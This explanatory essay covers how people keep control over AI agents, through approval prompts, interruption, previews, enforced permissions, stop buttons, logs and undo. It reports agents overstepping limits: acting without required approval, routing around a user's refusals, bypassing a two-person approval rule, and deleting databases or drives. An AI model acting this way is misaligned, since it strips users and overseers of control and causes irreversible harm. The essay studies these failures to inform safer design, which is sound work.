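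Even an attentive user can have less control than the settings suggest. Michael and Roesner set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and found that it sometimes created an email draft without prompting them. Its stated reason was that their request implied permission. The only other settings were to always allow the tool or to block it. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way inside the app to permanently withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without access, but reopened sessions still had it. OpenAI's ChatGPT prompted for approval in its ordinary chat mode, but its agent mode used a remote browser that bypassed those settings and opened Gmail without approval.

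Michael and Roesner conclude that these products can give the appearance of control while reducing actual control. They tried the products in May and June 2026, and the companies may have changed them since. Research prototypes had a similar problem. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

Refusing a request may not settle what the agent is allowed to do, either. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, after which it stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex was still respecting the refusals. Someone who clicks "deny" when an agent asks to read a password file might be happy for it to find another solution, or might not want it to use the password at all, and the button doesn't record which.

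### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's answer to the worry about fatigue is that experienced users still supervise the agent, but move from approving each action to watching and intervening when necessary. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rises to over 40%. Interruptions also increase, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.)

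The figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, while someone who has turned approvals off can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore increase even if people stopped the agent no more often than before. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* offers a more sceptical interpretation of the same data, noting that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

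Users also interrupt for mixed reasons. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the largest group (32%) supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but most of these interruptions seem intended to steer the work.

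Salerno and colleagues' survey suggests that many people don't monitor agents closely. While 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents, 40.2% said they let them run with little active monitoring, and people could choose both answers. The survey also found that 42.1% sometimes skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because of limited time, fatigue or too much information.

Interrupting an agent protects the user only if they notice the problem in time and the agent stops. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, which is easy to follow. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people would watch one from start to finish. Late interruptions matter less in programming, where people can often test the code and restore an earlier version. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way, so relying on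 interruptions could work badly for payments or email.

Users can also step in when the agent stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic calls these stops an important kind of oversight. But according to its documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so people who use this new default may get fewer chances to step in than the earlier data would indicate.

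*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user notices them, which would directly test the watch-and-interrupt strategy. Anthropic ran a similar test with approval prompts, but not with people who let the agent run and watch it, so its data can't show whether those people would catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

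## Design principles for keeping people in charge

Approval prompts are only one of the controls designers can offer. Others apply before an agent proposes its first action or after it has finished, and a few work even when nobody is watching.

Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, condensed 168 recommendations from companies, articles and research papers into 18 guidelines:

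| When they apply | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| At the start | Make clear what the system can do; make clear how well it can do it |
| During use | Act and interrupt at suitable times; show relevant information; respect social norms; avoid reinforcing social biases |
| When the system is wrong | Make it easy to call on, to dismiss and to correct; do less when unsure what the user wants; explain why it acted |
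| Over time | Remember recent exchanges; learn from the user; adapt cautiously; invite detailed feedback; show how the user's actions will affect later behaviour; offer overall settings; announce changes |

"Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction" (2019) lists 18 design guidelines, eight of which match principles that Horvitz had proposed 20 years earlier. To check the list, 49 design practitioners looked for examples in 20 popular products, such as music recommenders and route planners. They found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. Products often failed to explain why they had done something. The exercise showed that the guidelines applied to real products and helped the researchers reword the unclear ones, but it didn't test whether following them gives people more control.

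The list also reflects the software of its time, which mostly made suggestions. It covers dismissing and correcting a system but not stopping one halfway through a task. Early drafts had separate guidelines about telling users when to take over and falling back on a human. Amershi and colleagues merged both into "do less when unsure" because they found few examples in products. Several proposals from 2026 deal with agents that act.

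### Before the agent acts

Before acting on a request, an agent could show its interpretation and let the user change any part. For "clear out my old emails", it might show "Move newsletters and notifications older than a year to the bin, but keep receipts". If "old", "clear out" and the user's unstated exceptions each have three plausible readings, the request could mean 27 different things. An agent that independently guesses each of the three correctly 70% of the time gets them all right only 34% of the time.

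In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (November 2026), Wang and Pushkarna applied this idea to making pictures, stories and videos. They worried that once people see a polished result, they adjust it and lose sight of what they originally had in mind, so their tool shows its assumptions before it generates anything. It draws a diagram of the scene, with solid borders around things the user mentioned and dashed borders around things the AI assumed, and the user can edit both. It also asks three questions, each with several possible answers and a "You Decide" button that leaves the choice to the AI.

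Eight people tried the tool for half an hour and rated its effect from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change. The average was 4.09 for sense of agency and 3.89 for control, but only 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship (willingness to claim public credit). All eight said the tool's questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did. One designer said the questions "illustrated for me the things I didn't think through". Another participant felt no ownership of the result after picking from the AI's options at every step, and was no longer sure it was what they had wanted.

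Wang and Pushkarna's study had no control condition. Participants compared the tool with their memories of other tools, worked at the same institution as the researchers, and had just watched a demonstration, any of which could have raised the ratings. The study also measured only how much agency participants felt, not whether the pictures came closer to what they wanted. Kazemitabaar and colleagues did compare versions in their data-analysis study. People felt more in control when they could edit the AI's assumptions, but they didn't reliably miss fewer errors.

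In a survey by Mittal and colleagues, experienced users rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures, at an average of 1.9 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for bypassing a security control. This supports Horvitz's assumption that an unnecessary question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, although people rating a single scenario may not be thinking about fifty such questions in a row.

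A preview shows what the agent is about to do. *Assistant or Actor?* recommends one before any action that is irreversible or visible to other people. For example, the agent would show a draft of an email before sending it. Mittal and colleagues suggest a "dry run" of the whole task when the consequences are serious or the request is vague. For the inbox, the agent would run its search and list the messages without moving them.

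In the student study, 15 of 20 participants asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. They had just used an agent that sent an email without showing it to them, so their requests are evidence of what they felt was missing. The study didn't test whether previews would have helped. Previews also slow the agent down, and if later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, the agent may have to guess at those steps in the preview. When a user approves an action on a list of messages, the approval should apply to the exact list they saw, because a second search an hour later could pick up different messages.

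Designers can also separate advice from action. In an advice mode, the agent could read and search but would not have the tools to buy, send or delete. Wang and colleagues point out that if Operator had only been able to report, the journalist who asked for cheap eggs would have received a list. Telling an agent to stick to advice is less reliable than withholding those tools. One Reddit user quoted by Mittal and colleagues wanted only recommendations, but the agent started rewriting the document.

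The students in *Assistant or Actor?* trusted the agent most when it compared internship offers and left the decision to them, which hints that separate modes for advice and action could increase trust. But separate modes add a step when people want both. People may also forget which mode is on, a mistake aviation researchers call mode error.

### Seeing and redirecting the work

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) say that people working with automation need observability and directability. Observability means people can see what the system is doing and what it will do next, and directability means they can easily redirect it when they see a need to.

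*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) develops both ideas with examples from aviation. Pilots on highly automated flight decks sometimes wondered what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. Automation could also hide a growing problem. When ice built up on a wing, the system compensated without telling the crew until it was close to its limits, so the crew might take over too late or be unprepared for what followed. An email agent could hide a problem in the same way if it couldn't tell which messages were personal and kept guessing through hundreds of them without telling the user.

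Klein and colleagues warn that an alarm with a fixed threshold usually goes off too early or too late. Displaying information doesn't guarantee that anyone notices it, either. During an army exercise the researchers observed, a commander called a staff member to check that they had seen a change on a shared display, because the display couldn't show whether they had.

Mittal and colleagues propose organising an agent's actions by goal. The inbox agent might show "Newsletters: 1,400 of 1,600 moved" and "Receipts: 12 unclear", with an option beside each to change the instruction. A chronological list of every search and click would contain the same facts, but the user would have to work out how each action related to the request. Participants in Shome and colleagues' study struggled to keep up with their agents' messages, so the problem is real, but nobody has yet tested whether organising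 actions by goal solves it.

Following and redirecting an agent also takes effort. Klein and colleagues call this the cost of coordination and say that everyone involved, including the machine, should try to keep it low. If supervising the agent takes longer than sorting the emails by hand, the agent saves the user no time.

### Limits and stop controls outside the model

An instruction such as "don't delete anything" works only if the model still has it and follows it. Klein and colleagues describe a stronger kind of limit, a policy that regulates a system without needing its cooperation. This is possible with a language-model agent because the model only requests actions, and other software carries them out. That software, or the service it connects to, can check each request against a rule. For example, an email service will reject a request to delete messages permanently if the agent's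 account lacks that permission, even if the model has lost or misinterpreted the instruction.

The case for such limits comes mostly from failures where people had relied on instructions, such as the deletions by OpenClaw and Replit's agent. Many users still rely on instructions. When Mittal and colleagues asked how people would prevent a failure from happening again, the most common answer was to change the instructions, which made up 36% of the proposed remedies. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions than people who had experienced one. The latter may prefer instructions because they are easier to change, or because their products don't offer specific enough permissions.

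*Assistant or Actor?* proposes standing rules for each type of action. Under one kind of rule, the system asks the user once, for instance before saving a file, and then remembers the answer. But people faced with too many settings may choose very loose or very strict ones just to finish.

Enforced limits can also fail if the agent has more access than anyone realises. The Cursor agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds used an access key that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete databases. In another case described by Wang and colleagues, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. These cases are a reason to give each agent its own account, with only the permissions the task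 needs and an expiry time. Somebody then has to predict which permissions the agent will need, and a wrong prediction can block legitimate work.

A stop control should be just as independent. A typed "stop" may have to wait until the model reads it, and the model then has to obey. A button that bypasses the model could work as follows:

1. The user presses the button.
2. The software that carries out the agent's actions stops accepting requests from the model.
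3. It cancels any waiting actions and any programs or other agents that the agent has started.
4. The email service suspends the agent's access, in case the earlier steps fail.
5. The user sees what the agent had already done.

In the incidents Wang and colleagues studied, people who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation with the agent, through a second device, an administrator or, in one case, the police. They argue that users need more controls between handing over a task and shutting down the whole system. A pause button would help, as would a way to exclude one folder while the rest of the work continues.

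A stop button can't prevent what happens before someone presses it. Suppose an agent deletes five messages a second, the user takes 30 seconds to notice, and the button takes one second to work. The user loses 155 messages. If the software has to finish a batch of 500 before stopping, they lose all 500. When a single command can delete everything, only a limit set beforehand will help. Stopping halfway can also cause problems, such as a deposit paid without a confirmed booking, so step 5 matters as much as speed.

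### Reports, logs and undo

An agent's account of its own work can be wrong, so Mittal and colleagues want interfaces to provide evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or a short replay. When programming, one of their survey participants already reviews the list of changed lines instead of relying on the agent's summary. For the inbox, the agent could still write the summary, while the email service could independently report how many messages were in each folder before and after, and which senders they came from. Replays, however, take time to watch and may record private information.

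A log keeps the details that a short report leaves out. *Assistant or Actor?* recommends listing every file the agent reads, creates or changes, partly because several students were uneasy that the agent had looked at unrelated financial documents while searching for a payment deadline. A log requires no approval, so it doesn't interrupt the user. But it can become so detailed that people ignore it, and it doesn't prevent harm. When someone tricked a financial company's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records, the system logged the export only after the data had left.

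Wang and colleagues argue that designers can't just add an undo button later, because whether an action can be undone depends on what it left intact. Google's coding agent Antigravity was supposed to clear temporary files from one project but deleted everything on a drive. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed a different member from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. Keeping a complete log would not have reversed either action.

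The agent's permissions therefore have to ensure that its actions can be undone. An inbox agent could move messages to a folder from which they can't be permanently deleted for 30 days, and an email service could hold outgoing messages for a minute before sending them. The drawback is usually some delay or extra storage. It is greater for someone who deletes messages for privacy, because the messages still exist.

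### Slowing people down on purpose

Most of these principles aim to make control easier, but Didion and colleagues argue that designers should sometimes make it harder to give an instruction. Because people in their points game showed no binding for the final movement, the researchers conclude that people won't instinctively feel responsible for what a computer does on their instructions. Where responsibility matters, they suggest adding friction, meaning a pause or an extra step that makes people think about what they are about to cause.

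They didn't test friction, and no version of their game included a pause. Being able to specify the result raised people's judgements of responsibility. Their data therefore support letting people make meaningful choices more directly than they support slowing people down. Other research suggests that the amount of friction matters. Didion and colleagues cite a data-entry study by Gould and others, which found, according to its title, that brief lockouts encourage people to check their input, while longer ones encourage them to switch tasks.

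Friction may also become routine. Someone who has to type "DELETE" before every deletion will soon do it without thinking, just as Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. Designers could save friction for rare, irreversible actions and choose a step that people can't complete automatically. Before permanently deleting messages, for instance, the agent might show three of them and ask whether the user wants to keep any. The user would at least have to look at them, though even this could become a habit.

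A more basic objection to friction is that it can increase users' responsibility without increasing their control. Ticking "I have reviewed these 2,140 messages" makes the user easier to blame for a mistake, but it doesn't help them prevent one if they had no practical way to review the messages. Asking people to accept responsibility is reasonable only if they can see the likely consequences and refuse them.

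### Tested, inferred and conflicting principles

User studies have mostly tested what happens before an action. They give fairly good evidence that people feel more in control when they can see and edit an AI's assumptions, and weaker evidence that this helps them catch mistakes. Researchers have also tested approval prompts on large numbers of people, with discouraging results. Enforced limits, independent stop controls, system-based reports and undo would do the most for actual control, but the arguments for them come mainly from incidents in which people didn't have them.

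Engineers can test some of these principles without users. They can send a forbidden request and check that the email service rejects it, or press stop and count how many messages the agent still moves. They need a user study to learn whether people will find these controls, understand them and use them in time. Wang and colleagues propose changing only the agent's setup, with the model and task held fixed, and recording whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure.

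Some principles also conflict. Amershi and colleagues want systems to learn from their users, but Klein and colleagues point out that a more adaptable agent may be less predictable. The guideline about adapting cautiously reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. For example, an agent could learn which newsletters a user never reads, but get the user's agreement before changing its rules about when to ask.

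Visibility has limits, because every extra update makes the others easier to miss. Klein and colleagues reject the advice to make automation barely noticeable, but they also don't want agents to overwhelm people with minor messages. Showing exceptions first and keeping the rest in a log is a reasonable compromise, if the agent can recognise an exception. Friction conflicts with the guidelines on ease of use, but not every command needs it. Stopping an agent should always be easy, while permanently deleting something can take longer.

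### "Clear out my old emails" as a full design

The table applies these principles to the inbox, first for someone looking at a screen and then for someone using only their voice. Nobody has tested this combination, so the details are one possible design.

| Stage | With a screen | By voice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The agent shows editable choices: "older than one year", "keep receipts", "keep personal messages" | It states its interpretation in a sentence and asks about the biggest uncertainty |
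| Preview | It lists the messages by sender, with doubtful ones at the top | It gives the total and the largest groups, then describes a few doubtful messages |
| Limits | For one hour, the agent's account can move messages to a holding folder but can't send or delete any | The same |
| Progress | The display shows progress by goal and highlights anything unexpected | The agent speaks up only about problems, and answers "How far have you got?" |
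| Stop | A button suspends the agent's access | A physical button does the same, and so does the word "stop", which the device recognises without using the language model |
| Report | The email service supplies the number of messages moved, with a log and a restore button | The device reads out the same number and can restore a sender's messages on request |
| Permanent deletion | After 30 days, the user checks a sample and confirms | The device gives a reminder and reads out a sample, and deletes nothing without an answer |

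Because of the holding folder, the agent no longer has to guess whether "clear out" means archive, bin or delete, which reduces the 27 possible readings to nine. The user can easily reverse mistakes about age or exceptions, so the agent needs only one approval before it starts. Only permanent deletion has deliberate friction, and it happens weeks later, when the user has had time to notice if anything important is missing.

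Grouping by sender makes the preview practical. If the 2,140 messages come from 85 senders, a user who spends two seconds on each sender finishes in about three minutes, instead of the three hours needed to check every message. The user could still miss an important message from a sender who usually sends junk, so the agent puts doubtful messages at the top.

People who use voice alone have less control before the action. Reading out 85 names would also take about three minutes, but listeners can't skim the list or easily return to an earlier name. If the device reads only the ten largest groups and these contain 1,500 messages, the user never hears about the other 30%. Voice users therefore depend more on the limits and on being able to restore messages later. Amershi and colleagues found that voice assistants received the most "does not apply" ratings of any product type. One of their examples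 of easy correction in a voice assistant was a line of text reading "Tap to Edit", which requires a screen.

A blind user at a computer could go through the grouped list with a screen reader and get everything in the middle column, provided the designer labels the groups and buttons properly and has the screen reader announce changes. The spoken version is instead for someone who is driving, cooking or using a speaker without a display. That person may not want to discuss 2,140 emails at all, so the device should offer to prepare the list and wait until they have time to go through it.

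The design also makes the job take longer. A user who wanted to free up storage space would have an emptier inbox within minutes, but wouldn't get the space back until they confirmed the deletion a month later.
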